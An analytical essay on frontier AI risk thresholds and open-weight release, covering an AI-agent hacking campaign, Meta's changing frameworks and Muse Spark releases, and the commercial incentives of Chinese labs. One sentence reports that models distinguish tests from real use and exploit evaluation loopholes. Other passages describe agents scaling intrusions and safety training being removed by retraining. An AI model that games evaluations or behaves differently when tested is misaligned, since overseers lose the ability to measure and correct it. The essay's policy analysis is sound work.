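Some of what a model makes possible becomes visible only when people use it. On 29 October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike reported that Vapor Panda, a hacking group it links to China, had attacked more than 200 organisations in 11 days using AI agents. The group ran most of the work on a DeepSeek model and also used a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify. The targets included foreign ministries, telecommunications providers and American defence and semiconductor companies, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026).

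Counts of the victims vary with the standard of proof. CrowdStrike confirmed that intruders were active inside nine organisations. It also gave the news site CyberScoop a figure of about 140 compromised targets (The Vanguard USA, *CrowdStrike*, 2026), which includes cases where it had only moderate confidence.

The group used a program called ARTEX, which connects a language model to hacking tools and divides an intrusion among several agents. A person chose the targets and stepped in at decision points. In one case the operator also supplied login material stolen years before. The methods were familiar, but ARTEX carried them out faster. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers said that a person typing commands by hand manages up to 40 an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools* reports that he told Korean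 reporters the main threat was faster and larger versions of existing attacks, which organisations with good monitoring can still detect.

Pre-release tests are poorly suited to finding this kind of harm. OpenAI recognized the threat in 2025, when Wallace and colleagues wrote that they expected most catastrophic cyber harm to come from skilled attackers using AI to scale up their operations. But their tests, like those of the British and American institutes, measured whether a model could solve a difficult puzzle or finish one long attack, not how many ordinary attacks a single operator could use it to run at once. A model might fail at all the hardest exploits and still be very useful to a group like Vapor Panda.

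It is less clear how much DeepSeek's open weights contributed. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that ARTEX's documentation suggests it also works with models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The attackers might therefore have managed something similar with a closed model until its developer noticed and closed their account. Meyers thought that Vapor Panda might have cut its costs by running models on its own computers, in which case it had no account to close. But if it used DeepSeek's paid service, the case is evidence about how well a company monitors its users, and only weak evidence about the effects of publishing weights.

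In August, The Straits Times' *China's hackers use DeepSeek for attacks, researchers say* reported that Chinese state-linked groups had more than doubled their attacks since they started handing work to AI, according to the Taiwanese research firm TeamT5. This is limited evidence of uplift, because the groups may have had other reasons to attack more. TeamT5 also found that hackers liked DeepSeek because it was cheap to run and had weak safeguards. It had recorded no incidents involving Kimi K3, which its researchers thought was too expensive for hackers.

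Pre-release capability tests would rank Kimi K3 as the more dangerous of the two models, but attackers picked the cheaper one. OpenAI's study had listed ease of use among the factors its scores left out. The hackers' preference for weak safeguards also suggests that safeguards still deter some people, even though a skilled team can remove them. Training a model to refuse hacking requests therefore probably gives some protection against misuse, at least while a more compliant model is available elsewhere.

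A developer can apply what it learns from such incidents only to its next model. ARTEX's author withdrew the program in October because people had misused it, but copies still circulate.

### Whether the tests can support a line

Some researchers doubt that any existing test is good enough for deciding when to stop publishing models. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at the Mila institute in Montreal, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. He did not expect any amount of investment to change that soon. A model that completes an attack in a simulation has the ability to do it, but one that fails may still have it, because the testers may have used the wrong tools or given up too early.

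In the same month Anthropic, which has far more experience of such testing than most releasers, said it could not clearly rule out that its Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Zhang cites this admission as a sign that the industry has reached the limit Krueger described. Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers could miss a dangerous ability before release.

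When a model's test results are uncertain, an open-weight developer has fewer options than a closed one. In 2025 several companies could not rule out that their new models would help novices make biological weapons, so they released the models with additional safeguards. Open-weight developers mostly lack that option, so they have to either publish despite the doubt or withhold a model that may be harmless.

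Krueger's point is a strong argument against treating a passed test as a certificate of safety, but the tests can still help set a threshold. The gap between Kimi K3 and the closed leaders on ExploitBench was far too wide to be noise, and a releaser whose next model could take over a browser using half of the benchmark's flaws would know that its capabilities had jumped. The tests detect large jumps fairly well. They work poorly just below a threshold, where a company with a valuable model has most reason to interpret the results generously.

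When a test is inconclusive, the decision depends on whether the developer needs evidence of safety to publish or evidence of danger to withhold. DeepSeek's policy requires evidence of an adequate safety margin before it publishes the weights of a frontier-level model, so an inconclusive test should delay publication. A company that publishes unless its testers demonstrate serious marginal risk will publish after the same result, even if both companies are honest about the scores.

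A developer that requires a safety margin must also allow for improvements it can't test. OpenAI measured gpt-oss with the simple tools of 2025, and its researchers expected better tools to raise the scores. Kimi K3 may be too expensive for most hackers in 2026 but affordable a few years later. Wallace and colleagues thought even small open-weight models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

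The first premise therefore holds better for cyberattacks than for biology. Evaluators can let a model attack a copy of a real browser engine or a simulated company network and see how far it gets. In biology they mostly ask questions about laboratory work and compare the answers with those of experts, because nobody can test a model by letting it help build a pathogen. By Zhang's reading, the best models of 2025, including open-weight ones, were already within five points of the expert score on an OpenAI test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. The test can't measure how much such a model would help a novice at a laboratory bench, so a releaser setting a biology threshold would have to guess.

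## Meta's stated thresholds and what it has released

No company that publishes model weights has written more than Meta about when it would stop publishing them. Meta's record is therefore the best available test of the second premise, that a developer who recognises that a model is dangerous will withhold it.

Meta's first promises were informal. In April 2024 Mark Zuckerberg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Meta strongly favoured open source but had not committed to releasing everything it made. He said the company would withhold a model if its abilities changed in kind and Meta felt that releasing it would be irresponsible. Three months later, when Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, he argued in an essay that open models would be safer than closed ones because more people could examine them. He added that openness cost Meta little because selling access to models wasn't its business.

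He did not explain what a change in kind would look like, or who at Meta would decide that one had happened. In May 2024, though, Meta had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary agreement from a summit in Seoul in which AI companies promised to set thresholds for severe risks. Meta published its thresholds in February 2025.

### The first framework

Meta's Frontier AI Framework (2025) centers on six outcomes that the company wants to prevent. Three are cyberattacks, in which an AI system breaks into a well-protected corporate network from start to finish, finds and exploits serious unknown flaws in popular software before defenders can patch them, or runs scams that do widespread economic damage. In the other three, people with little skill make known chemical or biological weapons of medium impact, skilled groups make biological weapons as bad as the worst known ones, or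 groups with extensive resources develop new ones. Meta left out harms that people could already cause with existing tools, that build up slowly, or that could still be repaired.

For each outcome, Meta wrote one or more threat scenarios, which are events that might be enough to bring it about. In one of them, a small cell of people with low or moderate skill succeeds at complex laboratory work. Meta then listed abilities a model would need to make this possible, such as graduate-level knowledge of biology and chemistry and skill at explaining technical material to a non-expert. Testers look for those abilities first. If they find them, they test more closely and may run an uplift study, in which one group attempts a task with the model and a control group attempts it without.

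The results put the model at one of three levels. A moderate model gives no significant uplift, and Meta may release it. A high model significantly improves performance on tasks that a catastrophe would require, but doesn't make any threat scenario possible. Meta promised not to release such a model, to limit access to a core research team, and to work to reduce the risk to moderate. A critical model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, and Meta could not mitigate that risk in the deployment it had planned. Meta promised to stop developing such a model and to restrict access to a small number of experts.

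Meta set no numerical thresholds between the levels because it considered the science of evaluation too weak to support them. Instead, experts discuss the evidence, senior staff approve the judgement about uplift, and a "leadership team" approves the release.

Meta's definitions loosen its promise not to publish anything that gives significant uplift. *Meta's Frontier AI Framework*, a commentary by the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, criticised the word "uniquely" as unclear and as a quiet way of narrowing the thresholds. Meta's appendix does define the term, counting a model as uniquely enabling only if the scenario would not occur without that particular model.

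Suppose DeepSeek had already published a model that could guide a small cell through making a weapon, and Meta then built one just as good. Meta's model would not be critical, because the cell could use DeepSeek's instead. It would not fit the high level either, because a high model doesn't enable any scenario and this one does. An uplift study would probably not reveal the danger, because Meta lets the control group use existing AI models as well as textbooks and the internet. People using Meta's model would do about as well as people using DeepSeek's, so the measured uplift would be close to zero.

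This is marginal risk measured against a moving baseline, so a company following such a rule would refuse to be the first to release a model with a dangerous ability but could release one once another developer had done so.

The framework also covered few models. Meta defined frontier AI as models more capable than the most advanced ones in existence (the wording in the framework's introduction is "match or exceed"), and it rarely had such a model. The two Llama 4 models Meta published in April 2025 scored 18 and 13 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. Its next major model, a year later, scored 52. Meta would probably have done everything the framework required in its first year anyway.

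Meta could also reconsider a critical rating. If a model seemed to enable a scenario, the company would pause development and check whether other obstacles remained between that scenario and a catastrophe. If it found any, it would add them to the framework as new scenarios, and the model's rating could drop to high. This is defensible, since completing one step in a test is far from having a weapon, but it meant that Meta could move the threshold after a model had reached it.

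### What Meta changed in April 2026

Meta issued a second version, now called the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, on 7 April 2026. It keeps the three levels but changes the test and the consequence for each.

| Level | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | The model would uniquely enable a threat scenario, and Meta can't mitigate the risk in the planned deployment. **Stop development.** | Continued development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta can't mitigate the risk in the planned deployment. **Develop with mitigations.** |
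| High | The model gives significant uplift towards a scenario without enabling one. **Do not release.** | Deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario. **Deploy with mitigations.** |
| Moderate (in 2026, "moderate or lower") | The model gives no significant uplift. **Release.** | The model could not substantially contribute to any scenario. **Deploy.** |

Meta's change log shows that "substantially contribute" replaced "uniquely enable" as the main standard, though the old phrase remains in half of the definition of "critical." A model contributes substantially if it is "a material factor" in the outcome. That is a much lower bar than requiring that the outcome would not happen without the model.

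A less noticeable change matters about as much. In 2025 Meta considered only outcomes that nobody could achieve with existing tools and resources. In 2026 it considers outcomes that nobody could achieve with existing tools other than general-purpose AI. A rival's published model therefore no longer counts as an existing tool, so in the hypothetical case above Meta could not excuse its own model by pointing to DeepSeek's. This only partly fixes the problem, because Meta still gives the control group in an uplift study access to existing AI models.

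Meta widened the outcomes too. In 2025, the network break-in counted only if it succeeded against state-of-the-art protection. Now it counts if the target has security typical of its kind, the damage is large, and the attack takes much less money or time than it would without frontier AI. That could cover a campaign like Vapor Panda's, in which AI agents mostly sped up familiar methods. Meta added an area of risk called loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or shut down an AI system. It also counts a model as frontier AI if the model is likely to be more capable in a dangerous field than Meta's earlier ones, or if training took at least 10^26 arithmetic operations. A model that trails the industry's leaders can therefore now need the full assessment.

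Meta made it easier for a model to count as dangerous, and also easier to deploy a dangerous one. At every risk level, the company may now deploy a model once it has shown that its mitigations reduce the risk to moderate or lower.

The practical difference is smaller than the new headings suggest. The old rules also required staff to work on bringing a model rated high down to moderate, and did not clearly bar its release once they had done so. For a model rated critical, the old rules halted work only until Meta had identified adequate mitigations, while the new ones require Meta to have implemented and tested them. The default for a model rated high has changed from keeping it inside the company in 2025 to releasing it with safeguards in 2026.

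Meta also removed a sentence about its intention to continue openly releasing models. The new text mentions sharing weights only where that is consistent with the framework's processes.

### How the rules apply to published weights

Meta applies the same standards to open, API and closed releases, according to *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), its post about the new version. But a model can meet those standards for one type of release and not another, because Meta assesses whether the safeguards are good enough for the planned deployment.

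If a model could help a small terrorist cell grow a pathogen, Meta might reasonably conclude that the safeguards on its own servers reduce the risk to moderate, but it could not count on those safeguards once people had downloaded the weights. Keeping the weights private would then be the easiest mitigation. Meta's framework can therefore lead it to withhold a model, as the argument predicts, even though the framework contains no rule against open weights.

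The phrase "cannot be mitigated" has the same effect at the critical level. A model that would uniquely enable a threat scenario if people could download it might not be critical as a hosted service, so Meta can sometimes lower a model's level just by changing how it plans to release the model.

Meta commits to harder tests for open releases. For a hosted model, it considers attackers who can only send requests and try to trick the model into answering, but for an open-weight model it also considers attackers who can train the model further. Its testers are supposed to do this training themselves, in the dangerous subject, to estimate how capable someone could make the model. They may also build a version that never refuses, much as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This commitment is more demanding than DeepSeek's promise to test without server-side filters.

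The 2026 version also sets some numerical thresholds, such as in cybersecurity, where a model stays at "moderate or lower" if it solves under 75% of simple hacking puzzles in every category, with ten attempts at each. That ceiling is fairly low. If all the puzzles were equally hard and the attempts independent, a model would reach 75% with only a 13% chance of success on each attempt (1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.75).

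Meta provisionally rates a model that reaches the ceiling as high and will not deploy it until testers have tried it on realistic targets. Meta's examples of results that would confirm the rating are completing an attack on a simulated corporate network within ten attempts without setting off standard alarms, and producing a working exploit for a critical flaw in widely used software.

Other companies may already have published models close to that line. GLM-5.3 built Firefox exploits, but from patches, whereas Meta's scenario is about undiscovered flaws. Kimi K3 completed one network attack, although the network had no defenders to alert. Read strictly, Meta's rules might therefore stop it from publishing a model no better than Z.ai and Moonshot models that anyone can download.

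In biology, Meta's numbers measure refusals. As an illustration, Meta would expect a model rated above moderate to refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on BioTIER, a test that includes information useful for developing biological weapons, and at least 40% of the time when testers use typical tricks to get round the refusals. Meta's filters and monitoring still apply to a hosted model that answers unsafely more than half the time under attack, but not to a downloaded one. If Meta takes seriously its promise to consider people who retrain the model, refusal training alone can't justify publishing a model rated high in biology. Meta would have to show that the model lacks the dangerous knowledge.

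Meta now gives the decision to its Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk instead of the 2025 leadership team, which makes responsibility clearer. The two assign the model's level. According to one passage, either of them can then approve a deployment or ask for more work, but another passage requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. The Chief AI Officer, Alexandr Wang, supervises the director and also runs the laboratory that builds the models, so the person who judges a borderline result is also in charge of getting models released. An internal team reviews the process, the board oversees it, and employees can report breaches confidentially, but nobody outside the company can stop a release.

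### Muse Spark

In *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter dated 30 July 2025, Zuckerberg had already written that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source" because AI systems that surpass people would raise new safety concerns. He also called for sharing the benefits as broadly as possible. In 2024 he had treated a model too dangerous to publish as a possible future exception, but by 2025 he was writing as if Meta would routinely choose which models to open.

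On 8 April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark without its weights. The Decoder reported that Meta had not done this with a model before. People could use the model through the Meta AI app and website, and selected customers got a private preview of an API. Only three models scored higher on the Artificial Analysis index. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) described the model as small and fast by design and said the next generation was in development.

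The case that Meta kept Muse Spark closed because of danger rests on its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*. The company judged that the model's chemical and biological capabilities had probably reached the high level before any safeguards. It then added protections and released Muse Spark as the model behind Meta AI. Meta described the protections as filtered training data, safety training, guardrails in the product, and automatic monitoring of live traffic. The last two run on Meta's servers and would not come with a download. In May, Wang said the company's safety checks had ruled out opening the model.

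On 7 April, Meta changed "do not release" to "deploy with mitigations", and the next day it released Muse Spark, which it had rated as probably high. Perhaps it rewrote the rule to suit the model. But the new test for a high rating was easier to meet than the old one. Under the 2025 test of significant uplift, Muse Spark might have counted as moderate, and Meta would then have been free to publish the weights. The public evidence isn't enough to tell whether the revision loosened or tightened the rules for this model.

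Meta did not present the closure as permanent. Zuckerberg wrote on Threads that the Muse family would include new open-source models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). Wang said that Meta planned to open future versions. In July the software engineer Osmani called publishing a frontier model's weights "a genuinely fraught decision", because competition, safety and regulation pushed companies towards caution.

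### From Muse Glimmer to Muse Spark Open

Meta turned back towards open weights on 10 August, when it released the weights of a small model, Muse Glimmer, and promised to publish those of the larger Muse Spark 1.2 in the next few weeks. Zuckerberg also published an essay of more than 6,000 words about AI and its governance. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported that the essay set Meta apart from OpenAI and Anthropic, which keep their models proprietary and had lobbied the American government for help against large-scale distillation.

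Muse Glimmer was an easy model to publish because Meta rated it moderate or lower and anyone could already download models about as good. It has 30 billion parameters, few enough to run on a single data-centre graphics processor, and Meta released it under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits almost any use. According to the scores published in Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), it solved 76.0% of the problems on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, compared with 77.2% for Alibaba's slightly smaller Qwen3.6-27B and 66.6% for Google's Gemma 4, which has 31 billion parameters.

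Meta made the bigger commitment with Muse Spark 1.2. It released the promised weights on 15 October, 66 days after the announcement, under the name Muse Spark Open. On 2 September it had launched a newer version, Muse Spark 1.3, and would not say whether it would release that model's weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*).

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives the model's size as 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time. The model runs on two high-end Apple desktop computers, so a person could use it at home without involving an outside company. By Meta's own figures, it was strong but not the best open-weight model available. It scored lower than Kimi K3 on one programming benchmark (76.4 to 85) but higher on a test of choosing and using tools, according to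 Arab 48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026), which relays a report by the technology site SiliconANGLE.

Meta cited two reasons why it could now publish the weights. It had given the model additional safety training because open weights "carry their own considerations", and it had tested the model and found that it met the thresholds for release.

Neither part is enough to explain the change since May. Attackers can remove the extra safety training. The thresholds Meta applied came from a Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, its third name for such a document in 20 months, so the April wording may not be the standard that the model had to pass. Meta published detailed results in the model card released with the weights but promised the full evaluation report for later. In April it had said it would publish preparedness reports alongside releases, and had promised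 to update a report if it moved a model from closed deployment to open release. Meta therefore released the weights, which it cannot recall, before outsiders could see the full evidence.

The release could still be consistent with Meta's rating of the original Muse Spark. Meta might have filtered dangerous biology out of the training data more thoroughly, leaving version 1.2 with less knowledge of it. Or further tests might have shown that the "likely" high rating was too pessimistic. In either case the thresholds would have worked as intended, with Meta withholding one model and later releasing one that was safer or better understood.

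A third possibility is that Meta accepted trained refusals as a sufficient safeguard for open weights, despite its promise to consider attackers who retrain the model. This is plausible because the October announcement emphasised extra safety training and "strong safeguards". Test results from a version retrained to be dangerous would help to rule it out.

Meta could also have reasonably argued that its model added little risk, because Moonshot had published Kimi K3's weights in July. Meta's April framework leaves less room for that argument than the 2025 version did, because Meta no longer counts other companies' AI models among existing tools when it decides which outcomes are new.

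### Whether danger or business decided

On the reading most favourable to Meta, the company did what Zuckerberg said in 2024 it would do. It published Llama models while they were well below the frontier. When it built a model that probably crossed its biology threshold, it kept the weights private. It recorded that rating in a report when it released the model, a month before Wang cited safety as the reason for withholding the weights. It still published a small model that it considered safe. It released the weights of a version of the larger model only after more training and testing, taking more than twice as long as "a few weeks" usually means.

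Business motives also explain these events. Llama 4 had done poorly, so Meta gave up little by publishing it. Muse Spark was its first model in years that customers might choose over those of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. *Life After Llama*, a commentary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, interprets the private API preview as a move to compete with those companies for business customers, and The Decoder noted that Meta's enormous spending on AI had to start paying for itself. Zuckerberg had argued in 2024 that openness cost Meta little because it didn't sell access to its models, but that was no longer true once it had an API to sell.

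The October licence also looks commercial. Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media* reports that a business with more than $20 million in revenue over the past 12 months must sign a separate agreement with Meta before selling access to the model through an API. That keeps large cloud companies from reselling Meta's work without paying, but it doesn't restrain a criminal who downloads the weights. European rules wouldn't have given Meta much reason to open the model either, because the EU AI Act's exemptions for open-source models don't cover models that pose systemic risks.

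The events of April fit both readings, because Muse Spark was then both Meta's most dangerous model and its most valuable. October is more informative. By then Meta had launched a stronger model, Muse Wonder, and kept it closed. TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, citing Bloomberg, reports that Wang said Meta generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance. He described a rule based on how a model ranks among Meta's own, under which the best model stays closed and a weaker one can be released.

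Under a fixed danger threshold, a model that crosses it stays private until someone finds a safeguard that survives retraining. That could take years, and the lag in dangerous abilities grows in the meantime. Under Wang's rule, Meta can release a model as soon as it has built a better one. The lag then depends on how often Meta replaces its flagship, and each model it opens could be more dangerous than the last.

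Meta's release of Muse Spark Open after Muse Spark fits the rule about rank better, though the full evaluation could still show that the danger had fallen. Meta's thresholds probably contributed to its decision in April to keep Muse Spark closed, since the model had a biology rating that was hard to reconcile with publication. It is much less clear that the thresholds would have kept the model closed if it had remained Meta's best product for another two years, or if Meta had never had anything better to sell.

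Meta's restraint also changed little for the public. The original Muse Spark had been out for 190 days when Meta published the later version's weights. In June, though, Z.ai had released GLM-5.2, which one analysis placed level with GPT-5.4, a model that had outscored Muse Spark in April. People who wanted open weights of about that general ability waited roughly two months, and they got them from another company. (In biology the wait may have been longer.)

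Muse Wonder will be a better test of Meta's thresholds. If Meta publishes the model's weights soon after a successor arrives, with more refusal training but no evidence from a retrained version, its thresholds do not determine what it releases. If Meta keeps Muse Wonder closed after it is no longer the flagship, while publishing models that are equally good at coding but lack its dangerous abilities, revenue would not easily explain the decision.

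## Commercial reasons to publish weights or keep them

Meta could give Llama away because it earned its money elsewhere. A start-up that publishes an expensive model has to recover the cost of training it some other way. How it does so determines how much it would lose by withholding a dangerous model. The more it would lose, the less likely the third premise is to hold, which is that commercial interest will not override a decision to withhold.

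### How giving a model away pays

A company whose model is only the tenth best in the world will not sell much access to it, because buyers tend to want the best model or the cheapest. Publishing the weights at least gets the company noticed. Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.ai, gave this as a reason his company started publishing its flagship model's weights. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) recounts that Z.ai kept its flagship closed in 2024. DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 then persuaded Z.ai's leaders that a company could become famous by publishing weights and still earn something from its API and partnerships. "You need to expand the cake first and then take a bite of it," Li told the newsletter ChinaTalk.

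The recognition a company gains from publishing also helps it hire. Researchers at Chinese laboratories see open releases as a way to gain worldwide credibility in their field, according to Stanford HAI. People who want that credibility have a reason to join a company that publishes. Once several companies publish good models for free, others find it harder to stay closed. Baidu's chief executive had been one of China's loudest defenders of closed models, but in June 2025 the company published its Ernie 4.5 models.

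Publishing weights also lets a company use other firms' computers to serve its model. A model needs chips every time it answers a question, so a company that hosts its own model must buy or rent enough chips for its busiest hours. Moonshot turned away paying customers in July 2026 when it stopped taking subscriptions for Kimi K3. After it published the weights, American cloud companies such as DigitalOcean could serve some of those customers. Kyle Chan pointed out to Scientific American that Moonshot could also keep selling its own subscriptions and API access.

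Chinese companies have another reason to publish weights, because many foreign customers will not send their data to a Chinese service. Li said that Z.ai had to be open to enter the American market, since "people just don't accept your API". An American bank that would not send its source code to Beijing might run a GLM model on its own servers or rent one from an American host. Publishing weights does not remove every worry, because the training data usually stays private. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Scientific American that organisations should be cautious about models whose origins they cannot fully examine.

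Finally, a company that sells computing can profit from releasing open models if they increase demand for it. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has argued that developers who run small Qwen models on their own machines also need cloud computing for their finished products (Jordamøn, 2026, *The open-source runway*). Alibaba markets Qwen as the core of a range of business software and names HP and AstraZeneca among its customers. Singapore's national AI programme chose Qwen as the base for its main language model. Stanford HAI thinks this choice may bring Alibaba's cloud more business across Southeast Asia.

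The weakness of this strategy is that the weights run equally well on a competitor's cloud. BestHub, a Chinese technology site, reports that the cloud businesses of ByteDance, Alibaba and Baidu sold cheap subscriptions to coding tools built on open-weight models, undercutting developers who had hoped to earn money from their own APIs. A cloud company can therefore make money from models it did not train. Alibaba is one of Moonshot's investors, and Moonshot reportedly trained Kimi K3 on up to 20,000 Nvidia chips rented from Alibaba's cloud, according to Xataka's *Los modelos abiertos de IA de China*, citing The Next Web.

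### Why the balance shifts near the frontier

All of these returns are worth most to a company that could not have sold much access to a closed model. Suppose, with invented figures, that a laboratory could earn $20 million a year by selling access to a mediocre model that it kept closed. If it publishes the weights, sales across every company that hosts the model come to $200 million a year. The laboratory gets 15% of that, or $30 million, which is $10 million more than it would earn by keeping the model closed.

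Now suppose the laboratory builds a model close to the best in the world, which would bring in $1 billion a year if kept closed. If the laboratory publishes the weights, total sales rise only to $2 billion, because the hosts compete on price and customers no longer pay a premium. The laboratory's 15% is $300 million, so publishing costs it $700 million a year. It also gains less from the attention because it is already famous.

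Training costs also give developers a reason to keep their weights. According to The Strategist, ChinaTalk noticed in April 2026 that some Chinese laboratories had started to keep their latest models proprietary, and concluded that the laboratories would not be able to afford to train expensive models and then release them for free.

Instead of closing the model, the laboratory could charge the other hosts. If those in the example had to pay it 30% of their $1.7 billion in sales, the laboratory would collect another $510 million, for a total of $810 million. That is still less than $1 billion, but the laboratory would not have to buy chips for 85% of the market, so it might make more profit.

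Moonshot has moved in this direction. Its licence for Kimi K2, released in July 2025, asked for a visible credit from products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. The licence for Kimi K3 requires anyone who sells the model as a service and makes more than $20 million a year to reach a commercial agreement with Moonshot. Reuters' *Alibaba plans to charge big users of its next open-source AI model* cites a person familiar with the terms as saying that Moonshot asks for up to 30% of the revenue. The revenue threshold fell to a twelfth of its old level in about a year. In December 2025, Stanford HAI had described Chinese developers as moving towards more permissive licences.

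This matters for the lag because a company that can earn enough from hosts has less reason to close its models, and a licence fee does not delay anyone's download. The arrangement only works if large hosts are willing to pay, and some are. DigitalOcean's chief executive confirmed to Reuters that the company has an agreement with Moonshot, and the Chinese IT company Chinasoft International disclosed one in a regulatory filing.

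Competition also limits what a closed developer can charge. In August Yicai commented that capable open alternatives would make it hard for closed providers to keep API prices high. In the example, the $1 billion is available only while nobody else publishes a model that is nearly as good.

### DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot

The four largest Chinese releasers have very different finances. The valuations below are Stanford HAI's, from December 2025, and the market has moved since.

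| Developer | Backers and value | How it earns money | Its strongest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | The hedge fund High-Flyer; about $15 billion, though estimates run from $1 billion to $150 billion | A very cheap API; installations on clients' own machines | Published, including V4 in 2026 |
| Z.ai | Alibaba, Tencent and state bodies, among others; about $5.6 billion | API and partnerships | Flagship closed in 2024, published from 2025 |
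| Moonshot | Alibaba and Tencent, among others; about $4 billion | Subscriptions, API and a share of hosts' sales | Published, Kimi K3 after 11 days |
| Alibaba | A listed company; about $380 billion | Cloud computing, API and licences | Max models closed, except Qwen3.8-Max |

DeepSeek's behaviour is the hardest of the four to explain by revenue. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, also co-founded High-Flyer, which paid for the research. In a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, he said that keeping a disruptive technology closed gives only a temporary advantage, and that OpenAI's secrecy had not stopped others from catching up. He considered DeepSeek's team its real advantage. He said that the company lost nothing important by publishing, that engineers take pride in seeing others build on their work, and that openness was more about culture than business. He also said that DeepSeek's problem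 was the supply of advanced chips, not money.

DeepSeek's conduct has mostly matched this. It published V4 in 2026 and made a 75% discount on its prices permanent, according to Xataka, which describes V4-Flash as the cheapest well-known model to use. But low prices can be a bid for market share, and publishing has brought DeepSeek business at home. Stanford HAI cites a March 2025 report that at least 72 local government agencies in China had built localised versions of its models into their systems.

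If DeepSeek earns little from its best models either way, withholding one would hurt its reputation more than its income, so its December policy is not a severe test of the third premise. That could change if it takes on outside shareholders. Liang was already talking to investors in May 2026 and told them that China had only 5% of America's computing power and was two years behind as a result (reported by Cheung and Wang).

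Z.ai would lose more. It published GLM-4.5 in July 2025 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, and it has no large cloud business of its own. By Li's account its foreign sales depend on openness, so a closed flagship might sell in China and hardly anywhere else. As far as the public record shows, the red lines in its framework have not yet cost it a valuable release. (Its co-founder Tang Jie has at least left room for closure. In 2025 he wrote in *People's Daily* that the industry should treat open and closed models as "two legs".)

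A company that depends on publishing may also come to think that the danger is small. Nobody has to be dishonest for this to happen, since its employees will find arguments for publishing easier to believe. A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang in July that publishing the largest Chinese models changes little. The engineer argued that most people lack the computers to run them at a scale that would threaten China, and that the United States, which has the computers, already has stronger models. This is reasonable about rival states but doesn't cover criminals, who can rent computers. GLM-5.3 built its Firefox exploits for about $1,000 each.

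Moonshot has commercial reasons both to publish its weights and to keep them. Its annual recurring revenue reached $300 million in June 2026, and Bloomberg reported that it planned to go public in as little as six months, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba's Qwen takes on Kimi K3 with open-weight Qwen 3.8*. Shareholders would presumably like the stronger revenue that Moonshot's marketing team expects from a closed model. For the 11 days between Kimi K3's launch and the release of its weights, people could get the model only through Moonshot's app and API, which The Decoder observed turned interest into customers. Still, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. So far, a shortage of chips and the money its licence brings in from hosts seem to outweigh the appeal of keeping the weights private.

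### Alibaba closes, opens and closes again

Alibaba has more computing capacity than the other three and already sells it to businesses, so it has the least need for other companies to host its models. It is also the only one of the four that has repeatedly withheld its best models since becoming known for open weights.

Jordamøn dates the change to September 2025, when Alibaba launched Qwen3-Max through its API without publishing the weights. This date slightly oversimplifies the change, because the earlier Max models were closed too. Qwen, the Alibaba team that makes the models, says in its model card for Qwen3.8 that this was the first Max-class model it had opened. Alibaba had been selling its largest model and publishing the rest. The Qwen3 models it opened in April 2025 came in eight sizes, from 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters.

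Alibaba then began to withhold models that it would previously have published. Around the start of April 2026 it launched three closed models within three days: an upgraded image generator; Qwen3.5-Omni, which handles sound and images as well as text; and Qwen3.6-Plus, built for multi-step tasks. It had published earlier versions of the first two, the original Qwen-Image and Qwen3-Omni. The company told developers that they would continue to get open models in "developer-friendly sizes", and it published one such model, Qwen3.6-27B.

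Cheung and Wang cite Chinese press reports from January 2026 that Alibaba's technical team wanted to release the weights in full, while managers cared more about API revenue. They add that this disagreement may have contributed to the departure of Zhou Jingren, then Alibaba Cloud's chief technology officer. Lin Junyang, who had led Qwen's technical work, appears to have left in early March, since the headline of NetEase's *林俊旸离职140天，Qwen3.8重回开源，阿里大模型还能打吗？* (2026) counts 140 days from his departure. The reasons for both departures are uncertain, but the closed launches that followed suggest that the managers were winning.

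Alibaba wants $100 billion a year in cloud revenue within five years, and has promised to spend $53 billion on AI infrastructure over three years. Jordamøn puts its cloud revenue in one quarter of 2025 at $4.15 billion, up 18% on the year before. At that rate it earns $16.6 billion a year, which would have to grow by about 43% annually to reach the target. Small open models can bring customers to Alibaba's cloud, but a strong model available only there gives them a much better reason to stay.

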